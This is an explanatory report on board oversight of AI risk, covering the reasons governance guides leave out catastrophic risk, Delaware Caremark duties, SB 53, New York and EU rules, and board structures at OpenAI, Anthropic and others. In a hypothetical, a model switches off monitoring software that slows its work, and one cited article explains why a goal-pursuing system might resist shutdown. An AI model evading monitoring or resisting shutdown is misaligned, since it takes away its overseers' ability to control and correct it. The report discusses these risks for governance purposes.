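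The case for saying nothing at all is weaker. A guide can explain in two sentences that some scientists fear losing control of AI and that the reader's company can do little about it. A director who reads them knows the problem exists and who is responsible for it. That matters because directors move between boards and invest other people's money, and because the million businesses together supply much of the developers' income. Leaving out extinction was therefore right for a guide to buying software, but it is harder to justify in a general course on overseeing AI.

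### Doubt

Doubt that superintelligence was near explains well why earlier books and magazine articles gave extreme AI risk little space. Most of those that mentioned superintelligence dismissed it as far off, and most of the researchers Etzioni polled in 2016 agreed. An author who followed expert opinion in those years had no reason to warn an ordinary company, such as a retailer, about it.

Doubt about extreme AI risk was probably not the main reason it received little coverage. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 (Goudarzi, 2023), but NACD's guide later that year left extinction out, and McKinsey's 2024 explainer still treated general AI as distant. McKinsey's advice changed much more in 2025, when its clients began to use AI agents, so it seems to have followed clients' purchases more closely than scientists' fears.

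Doubt about extreme AI risk also does not explain why a text would leave it out, since an author who doubts the risk can say so in one line. Boards insure warehouses that they do not expect to burn down, so doubt is not enough reason to ignore a danger either.

### Commercial interest

Consultancies earn a great deal from helping companies adopt AI. Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026) reports that AI services brought in a quarter of BCG's $14.4 billion revenue in 2025, or about $3.6 billion. BCG (2026) puts the share at over 40% when other technology work is included. Its chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, described a near "infinite need" for help with introducing AI. On its largest AI projects, more of BCG's pay now depends on results such as lower costs or faster growth for the client. Such contracts reward BCG for successful adoption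 but not for helping to prevent a catastrophe.

Other firms depend less on AI, but their AI business is growing fast. StrategyU's *The strategy consulting industry in 2026* reports that EY's sales of AI services grew by 49% in its 2026 financial year, while its total revenue grew by 4.7%. Accenture's new orders for generative AI came to $5.9 billion in 2025, only about 7% of all its new orders.

Several consultancies also have close ties to AI developers. In February 2026 OpenAI formed alliances with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini to bring its agents to more companies. Tom Quinn reported in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four firms already had deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic. Schweizer told Fortune (2026) that AI has to be "adopted at scale".

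In May, OpenAI launched a majority-owned company to install AI systems for businesses, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. The investors include McKinsey, Capgemini, Bain & Company and the Spanish bank BBVA, which had lent staff to the World Economic Forum for its board toolkit. McKinsey therefore now has a financial stake in an OpenAI business when a client asks it whether OpenAI's agents are safe to use.

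These ties are a good reason for clients to seek a second opinion, but they don't explain much of the earlier record. McKinsey's 2019 list already left out extreme AI risk, seven years before the alliances. Consultancies' general interest in selling advice is older than the alliances, and Bruno and Skoglund put consultancy at about 71% of the Big Four's revenue in 2023. But directors' associations, whose business is not installing AI systems, left out much the same things. The comparison is imperfect because companies that sell or use AI helped write some of the associations' guides. Still, if selling AI services were the main cause, those guides should have differed more from what the consultancies published.

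Self-interest could also lead people either to stress extreme AI risk or to leave it out, so it is weak evidence of whether either choice was justified. Security consultants sell their services by describing attackers, and a firm could sell tests of whether an AI agent obeys a stop command. Consultancies might gain from stressing the dangers of developers' products, because some developers now compete with them. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving into advisory work. The executives with the most to gain from AI signed the statement on extinction, and critics have suggested selfish motives for that as well, such as making the product sound powerful.

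### Did present harms compete with extinction?

Some researchers who study the harm AI already does, such as discrimination, think talk of extinction makes their work harder. The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. The letter cited research by Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, who objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said, adding that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters.

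The argument is that lawmakers, funders and journalists can deal with only so many problems, and someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm needs help now. Stories about a future machine may also distract from the companies responsible for today's systems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this reasoning into claims that each need evidence. One is that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, which made present harms easier to neglect. The paper offers a simpler account, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry about extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

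Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals' concerns about AI. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

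AI risks could plausibly compete for a place on a board's agenda. A person reading headlines can worry about two things at once, but a two-hour board meeting has a fixed length. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

But company filings don't fit the idea that concern about present harms pushed extinction out, because they also left out several of those harms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing in the 50 companies' reports they studied about AI's damage to the environment, workers losing their livelihoods to it, or AI-generated content polluting the supply of information, which are central concerns for many of the researchers who objected to the letter. Like extinction, these harms mostly hurt people outside the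 company, which seldom has to pay for them. Cyberattacks and privacy breaches, which the reports did cover, cost the company money directly.

The dispute over the letter also came too late to explain the consultancies' lists, which had taken shape by 2021, two years earlier. Many people in both camps want action on both kinds of danger. A policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, quoted by VentureBeat, agreed that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention.

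### How ideas travel between organisations

Researchers who study organisations have long noticed that ideas change as they spread. Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges described the process in "Travels of Ideas", a chapter of Czarniawska and Sevón's *Translating Organizational Change* (1996). They and their colleagues call it "translation", and mean more by the word than a change of language. Corvellec and Eriksson-Zetterquist (2017), in *Barbara Czarniawaska*, summarise how it works:

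1. Someone turns an idea into an object that can travel, such as a buzzword, a set of slides or a book.
2. People in another organisation pick it up and turn it into actions that suit their own needs and habits.
3. They repeat those actions until everyone takes them for granted.

In their example, a manager makes slides about the promise of digital technology. A colleague elsewhere gets a copy and concludes that their own organisation needs a new information system. The idea ends up as a budget, some software and a training course. New ideas catch on only if they fit categories people already have.

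"Responsible AI", the business label for programmes on fairness, transparency, privacy, security and accountability, followed this path. Researchers had shown that algorithms could discriminate. Consultants turned that concern into frameworks and checklists, which banks could give to the departments that already checked their models. There is now an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and BCG advertises that it was among the first 100 organisations to be certified.

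The risk of losing control of AI was harder to adapt for companies. McKinsey described AI agents as "digital insiders", which gave security departments a version of the problem they could work on. That version left out the scale of the danger, because no company department is responsible for preventing human extinction.

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) helps explain why advice so often takes the form of a technique. Shareholders and others expect managers to use efficient methods and keep improving them, but it is often hard to tell which methods work. Managers therefore adopt techniques widely believed to be both rational and new. Consultancies, management gurus, business media and business schools compete to supply these techniques. Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a short-lived, widely held belief, spread by these suppliers, that a technique is rational and new.

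His main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve a product. By one estimate, 90% of the Fortune 500 adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987.

Responsible AI meets both expectations because it promises progress and shows that someone is in charge. Delaying or stopping the development of more capable systems is the most direct response to the warnings, but it looks like the opposite of progress and gives a consultant little to put in a framework.

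Responsible AI can be a fashion and still address real problems, such as discrimination in lending. *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson's reply to critics, argues that fashions deserve serious study because managers adopt them to solve real problems as well as for psychological reasons. He also excludes techniques that rise and fall because a regulator first requires them and then stops, so what companies do only to comply with the EU's AI Act is not a fashion in his sense.

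Almost any change to an idea can count as translation, which is a weakness of translation theory. But the theory's narrower prediction, that a warning gets through where a department is ready to receive it, fits the evidence here. It explains why the texts include kill switches and insider controls but leave out catastrophe, and it applies to directors' associations as much as to consultancies. It also explains why so many texts are "diluted", when doubt alone would have led authors to reject the idea openly.

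### Climate change, cybersecurity and pandemics

Other warnings about risks to society as a whole have reached company boards by different routes. Boards meet in private, so the dates in the third column are approximate.

| Subject | A prominent warning | When it became a regular board subject | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1988: the scientist James Hansen tells the US Senate that warming has begun | About 2015–2021 | Investors and financial regulators |
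| Cybersecurity | 1998: a group of hackers tells the Senate it could shut down the internet in 30 minutes | About 2013–2014 | Losses at individual companies, then regulators |
| Pandemics | 2019: an international panel warns that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people | Early 2020 | The disaster itself |

Climate change is the most encouraging comparison, because efforts to get boards to consider it met most of the same obstacles. No single company could stop it, some executives doubted it, and oil companies had a strong commercial interest in playing it down. Studies cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that American companies often under-reported climate risk until regulators stepped in. The SEC issued guidance on climate disclosure in 2010. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned insurers that climate change could threaten financial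 stability, and two years later an international task force asked companies to disclose how their boards oversaw the risk. Investors also put pressure on companies. At ExxonMobil, about 62% of the votes cast by shareholders in 2017 supported a request for a report on climate policy, and in 2021 a small fund won three seats on the board.

It helped that the task force translated climate risk into financial terms. It divided the risk into "physical" risk, such as a flood at a factory, and "transition" risk, such as a law that makes an oil field worthless. A finance director could estimate either without deciding what the end of a stable climate would cost. Consultancies then sold services for measuring both, so their commercial interest came after others had created the demand.

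Cybersecurity needed no such translation once the losses began. In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, and within six months its chief executive had left. NACD published its first handbook on cyber risk for directors in 2014. The SEC issued guidance in 2011, updated it in 2018 and adopted firmer rules in 2023. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after new guidance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the quality of disclosure improved. A rule requiring every company to mention the risk of extinction from AI could easily produce boilerplate.

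Pandemics most resemble extreme AI risk, because the worst ones are rare, global and beyond any one company's power to prevent. Many boards first discussed pandemics seriously when their offices were closing. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis tournament were an exception. They could work out what a pandemic would do to them even though they couldn't prevent one, and they bought insurance that covered pandemics after the SARS outbreak of 2003. They collected more than £100 million when they cancelled the 2020 event.

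Insurance would be useless against extinction, and nobody would survive to learn from the loss. A smaller AI disaster might bring the subject to boards, as the Target breach did for cybersecurity, but it would be unwise to wait for one. The method used for climate change doesn't require a disaster. It includes transition risk, the financial risk from policy and market responses to climate change, and companies that deploy AI face a close equivalent. A serious incident anywhere could lead a government to restrict the most capable models or a developer to withdraw one. A supermarket's board can ask how the company would order stock the next morning if the model it uses were restricted or withdrawn.

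## Does the law require a board to consider catastrophic AI risk?

Directors of an ordinary company, such as a supermarket chain, have no legal duty to consider human extinction. California and the European Union now require the largest frontier AI developers to assess catastrophic risk, which gives those companies' directors duties related to it. New York will do the same from January 2027. The fines under the two state laws are small, but the laws matter to directors because of an older rule about what a board must know.

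### The duty of oversight

The rule comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Its courts once required little of directors. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that a board with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing among its staff.

*Caremark* (1996) asked for more. Shareholders of a healthcare company argued that its directors should have known that employees were breaking a federal law against paying for patient referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure that news of such problems reaches it. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), about a bank whose employees had broken a law against money laundering, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule. Directors can breach it in two ways:

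- They never set up any system of reports or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring "red flags".

Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Allen called this possibly the hardest claim to win in company law. But a director who loses may have to pay personally. Many company charters excuse directors from paying for careless decisions, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that these clauses do not cover bad faith.

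The duty became stricter in practice with the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). After a listeria outbreak in early 2015, Blue Bell, a large ice cream manufacturer, recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Managers knew about the contamination, but the board did not, and it had no committee or regular process for food safety, the company's most important risk.

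The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed the food regulator's rules and that managers discussed operations at board meetings. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) reports that the court rejected both arguments. Following the regulator's rules did not mean that the board was monitoring food safety, and managers at any company mention some operational matter at almost every board meeting.

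A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two fatal crashes involving one of its aircraft models. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), the court found that the allegations in the complaint were enough to suggest that the board had no system of its own for monitoring aircraft safety and had not responded properly to red flags, including press reports about the crashes.

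Both courts decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough for their cases to continue, not that the directors were liable. Even that was unusual, though Sidley's *Board's Good-Faith Oversight of "Mission Critical" Risks Insulates Directors from "Caremark" Claim* (2022) counts five such cases in the three years from 2019. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, and the parties settled the next day. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to reach trial.

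### Why a catastrophe is not enough

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on risky American home loans in 2007 and 2008, and its shareholders sued the directors for ignoring the warning signs. Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the oversight claims. The bank's audit and risk committee had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The warning signs were mostly public news, such as a column by the economist Paul Krugman and the bankruptcies of other lenders. They showed that the market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was doing anything wrong.

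Chandler, the judge, distinguished between wrongdoing and business risk. The duty of oversight exists so that directors can detect and stop fraud and other lawbreaking. Weighing risk against potential profit is the board's ordinary work, and a judge who already knows the outcome is badly placed to review that decision. Losses, "even catastrophic losses", are therefore not evidence of misconduct. Chandler asked why, if directors were liable for failing to foresee a crash, they would not also be liable for failing to profit from it.

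The opinion left room for some claims about business risk. But Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that had represented the bank, concluded in its 2009 paper *In re Citigroup* that such claims had become extraordinarily difficult to win.

The limit also protected the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had tampered with its updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. NACD's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the court treated cybersecurity as a business risk, so weak oversight would support a claim only if it involved breaking the law. Most of the victims were outside the company, but this did not strengthen the shareholders' case.

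Harm to outsiders has little weight in these lawsuits because a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. People who fall ill from contaminated ice cream have to sue under other laws. Their injuries matter to the duty of oversight mainly when the company has broken a law meant to protect them or has lost money because of the injuries. Shareholders also normally sue after the damage has happened, which would be no use if the damage were human extinction.

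### A retailer and a developer

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, points out that the courts also haven't given a clear test for which risks are "mission critical". Applying the doctrine to AI therefore involves some guesswork, and both companies here are invented.

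If a supermarket chain let an AI agent order its stock and the agent overestimated demand, the chain might have to throw away $300 million worth of goods. Its directors would almost certainly not be liable for the loss, because this is a business risk like Citigroup's.

Suppose the agent also decides how long chilled food stays on sale after a refrigerator fails, and customers fall ill. Food safety is central to a grocer's business and regulated by law. If reports on the agent's decisions never go higher than the head of logistics, the board's position is much like that of Blue Bell's board. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that any board may be in a comparable position if AI agents run more and more of the company's operations and nobody reports their risks to the directors. But even this argument would not oblige a grocer's board to consider whether AI might one day escape human control.

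The developer has a harder problem because its safety team reports, before a model is released, that the model can help a novice with several steps towards making a pathogen. The team also reports that in some tests the model switched off monitoring software that was slowing down its work. The directors' legal position depends on what happens to this report.

| What happens to the report | A later claim against the directors |
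|---|---|
| It goes to the chief executive, and the company has no procedure for sending it to the board | Strong, because the board had no system for a central risk |
| The board receives it, ignores it and approves the release | Strong, if shareholders can show that the directors understood what they were ignoring |
| The board discusses it, pays for an outside review, adds safeguards and approves the release | Weak, even if a catastrophe follows |
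| The board discusses it and delays the release | Very weak, because courts also defer to cautious business decisions |

The company's own test results are a much stronger red flag than a newspaper column about the housing market, because they concern a specific fault in its own product. But a board that takes those results seriously and still releases the model has probably met its duty. Delaware law requires directors to find out about a danger and pay attention to it, and lets them decide how much danger is acceptable as long as they don't knowingly break the law.

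A court might also decide that a model's safety is a business risk, as in the SolarWinds case. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* examines this question for AI systems that change their own code or training to get better at improving themselves. It calls safety and controllability "a plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment, but acknowledges that Blue Bell's case involved immediate physical danger and established regulation. Its clearest example of possible bad faith is a board that hears that a design will make a system impossible to monitor, then approves it without adequate controls.

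The article is unusual among legal texts for boards because it cites Bostrom and Russell and explains why a system pursuing a goal might resist being shut down. It also advises directors to require human approval before a system changes itself, and permanent records of every change. It comes close to "absorbed", although it devotes much more space to directors' liability than to how many people might be hurt.

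### What law firms tell directors

Most of the law firms' advice is closer to the consultancies' lists. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), written for the law firm Fenwick, explains the Caremark duty and names the risks a board should not ignore: legal compliance, privacy and cybersecurity, intellectual property, and effects on the workforce. It recommends adding AI to enterprise risk management, cataloguing every system and measuring each risk, but leaves out loss of control and catastrophe.

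Their best advice is about companies that use AI to look for internal problems. They tell directors to ask whether the system is flagging what it should, and to compare its warnings with those from auditors and regulators.

Other firms stress the board's role without saying much about the danger. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that a patchwork of oversight lower in the company is not enough. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* warns that boards cannot "remain passive" about a mission-critical risk. Bongiorno and colleagues add that AI models are harder to monitor because they are opaque.

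Lawyers do write about catastrophic risk when it appears in a statute. The phrase is in the title of Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and in a heading of Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. But both are about the rules for AI developers, so a retailer's director has little reason to read them.

Advice about personal liability can also encourage the defensive record-keeping that Michael Power described. A court will look for a committee, regular reports and careful minutes. These make it more likely that someone will raise a real danger, but they don't ensure that the directors will act on it.

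### Companies with a public purpose

Delaware also has public benefit corporations, which name a public benefit in their charters. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company.

The board of an ordinary company can also delay a dangerous product, since it can usually argue that a disaster would be bad for shareholders in the long run. A public benefit corporation's board could delay a model because of the danger to the public, even if it expected the delay to cost shareholders money.

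Enforcement is much weaker than the purpose suggests. Members of the public can't sue over the balance the directors strike, and the statute says directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can bring a claim. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For a developer worth $500 billion, a stock market listing would reduce the minimum from $10 billion to $2 million.

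A small group of worried investors could afford to sue the board, but they would probably lose, because courts uphold any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that decided to release a risky model after weighing the public's interests would usually pass this test too.

### Laws that name catastrophic risk

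| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of a large developer's governance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, including internal governance; pass staff warnings to directors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed and amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; a voluntary code adds oversight by a board committee or similar body |

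SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or "evading the control" of its developer or user. The definition covers both loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, with a threshold far below extinction.

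The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it identifies, reduces and governs catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state.

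SB 53 does not require the board to approve the framework. Its whistleblower rules involve directors most directly. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the safety team in the earlier example used this channel, the company would have to share the team's warning with the board even if the chief executive did not want to.

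The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a developer could earn back in minutes. Suppose following its framework would delay a release by a month and cost the company $1 billion. Paying the fine would be far cheaper, but under Delaware law, directors who knowingly chose to break the law would be acting in bad faith, even if the choice was profitable. Rhee, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats this as a separate form of bad faith and associates it with a case about the coal company Massey.

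SB 53 therefore gives shareholders a response to *Citigroup*, because a developer that ignores its framework has a compliance problem as well as a business risk. Stanford Law School argues that this gives the board's duty a basis in statute. But developers write their own frameworks and can make compliance easy by promising little. The law also sets no maximum chance of catastrophe. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited". California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

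Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 dropped the law's requirement to designate senior compliance staff and copied California's framework rules and definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can write further rules. The department already requires the boards of banks and insurers to oversee cybersecurity, and it could adapt that requirement for AI developers.

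Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The European Union's rules cover boards in the most detail. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

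The code also divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees systemic risk. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Internal auditors or someone in a similar role check the arrangements. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. The code could change practice substantially, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that a board-level risk committee provided oversight at only three of 12 developers.

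Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, so the board would no longer have the final decision. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Harm to outsiders would then cost the company money, so even directors who cared only about shareholders would have to consider it, at least until the company had nothing left to pay.

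## How do the boards of frontier AI developers oversee what they build?

State and European laws leave most safety decisions to the developers themselves, so a lot depends on their boards. A board that wants to stop a dangerous release needs reliable information about the model, and it needs the chief executive, staff and investors to accept its decision, or at least be unable to undo it. OpenAI's directors had trouble with both in November 2023.

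### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its mission became to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary too. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever held three of the six board seats. The other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work at OpenAI.

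On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Money was probably a motive as well as loyalty, since many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

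The directors had the legal right to do what they did, and no shareholder could vote them out. But they had no control over the staff or over Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power. If they had refused to back down, they could have destroyed OpenAI that week without slowing AI development much, because many of the researchers would probably have carried on with the same work at Microsoft, whose board has no mission to benefit humanity.

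It is also unclear how far the dismissal was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Two months later, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust the chief executive's reports.

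### OpenAI's safety committee

In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it that September, when the board made the committee independent of management and chose Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, to lead it. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have authority over charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for several promises:

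- The safety committee stays with the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings as an observer.
- On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission. Directors of other public benefit corporations have to balance their public purpose against shareholders' money.

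The board can use this power much more easily than the one it tried to use in 2023, dismissing the chief executive. A committee that can hold back one model for a month has an option between dismissal and doing nothing, and few employees would resign over such a delay.

The arrangement has weaknesses. When it began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so neither board was much of a check on the other. OpenAI's published safety framework leaves all final decisions to management, including how much remaining risk to accept. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the committee can review those decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. But the board can reverse a decision in time only if directors know that managers are about to make it.

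### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic changed who chooses its directors. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

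The trustees also had a small part in safety decisions. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, managers consulted the trust on changes to the policy and sent it their reports on what a new model could do and how well the safeguards worked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release the model. The officer was an executive whose job was to see that the company followed the policy. The board approved the policy and received the same reports.

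Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It explained its reasons at length, which developers often don't do when they weaken a commitment. But a promise to pause gives directors a fixed standard to hold managers to. Without one, directors have to argue each case on its merits, usually with people who know much more about the model.

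The trust would also help little in a crisis like OpenAI's. Its trustees can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but neither the trustees nor the directors can stop employees from leaving for a rival. The arrangement does make it harder for investors to vote out a board for being cautious.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI all belong to larger companies with ordinary boards, which also oversee advertising, social networks or rockets. In each parent company, one or two people control most of the votes: Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX. They can replace a director who opposes them. DeepMind's founders tried and failed to obtain an independent governance structure inside Google, as Suleyman recounts in *The Coming Wave*.

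The three developers' published frameworks contain little about boards. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that would review safety decisions. The version that replaced it in 2025 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Meta left decisions to a team of its leaders. It promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excludes any danger that another company's model already posed.

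xAI weakened its framework between February and August 2025. It had said that it would have outsiders test its safeguards, and dropped this. It had also said it would notify the police immediately in some emergencies, and changed this to "may". xAI did better on protecting employees who report problems. It was also originally a public benefit corporation and gave up that status by 2024, so its directors no longer had a public purpose to weigh against profit.

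These companies may do more in private than they publish. Large listed companies have audit committees and internal auditors, who could examine AI safety even if no published framework mentions it. But outsiders cannot check this, and a new director may not know what to ask for.

### Ideas borrowed from other industries

Banks, airlines and nuclear plants already have ways to keep a board informed about dangerous work. In a series of papers from 2022 on, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI developers adopt several of them. In "Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI", he applied an earlier version of the three lines model. Under it, the researchers and product managers who build a model would own its risks, risk specialists would advise and challenge them, and internal auditors would check both groups.

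Schuett argued that the model would help a developer find risks that every team assumes another team is handling. For example, a biology team may test whether an AI system can design a pathogen, and a security team may test whether outsiders can steal the system. Neither may have considered whether a thief could remove the safeguards and then ask it about pathogens. Internal auditors who look across both teams are more likely to notice that risk.

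In "Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function", Schuett argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than managers do, and serve as a contact for employees with concerns. He accepted that this might not be enough, but called it an obvious first step because developers would only be copying what other companies already do. The proposal depends on hiring auditors with the right expertise, since someone who has spent years on accounts can check that a safety test took place but may not recognise that it was too easy.

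Campos and colleagues later included these pieces in their 2025 risk framework, along with an executive in charge of risk and a committee that advises management. The framework also served as the standard for measuring how much of this the developers had adopted.

### Twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published an assessment of the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Three of the assessment's six researchers had also worked on the framework by Campos and colleagues. The six turned the ideal into 65 criteria in four equally weighted parts: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

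Each criterion has a score from 0%, if the company doesn't mention the subject, to 100%. A vague reference earns 10%, a partial description 25%, and a thorough one 75% or more. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, one for governance and the other for the remaining parts, and two more then compared the results across companies. Anthropic's four scores, for example, were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, and its overall score was 34%.

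OpenAI had the second-highest score, 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. Developers could improve governance most quickly because it can use existing structures such as board committees.

Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or below on board oversight. The researchers counted the other three as having a board-level risk committee: OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver, both at 90%, and Anthropic at 25%. But they noted that Anthropic had no designated risk committee and gave it credit for the role of its full board, so on a strict count only two companies had one.

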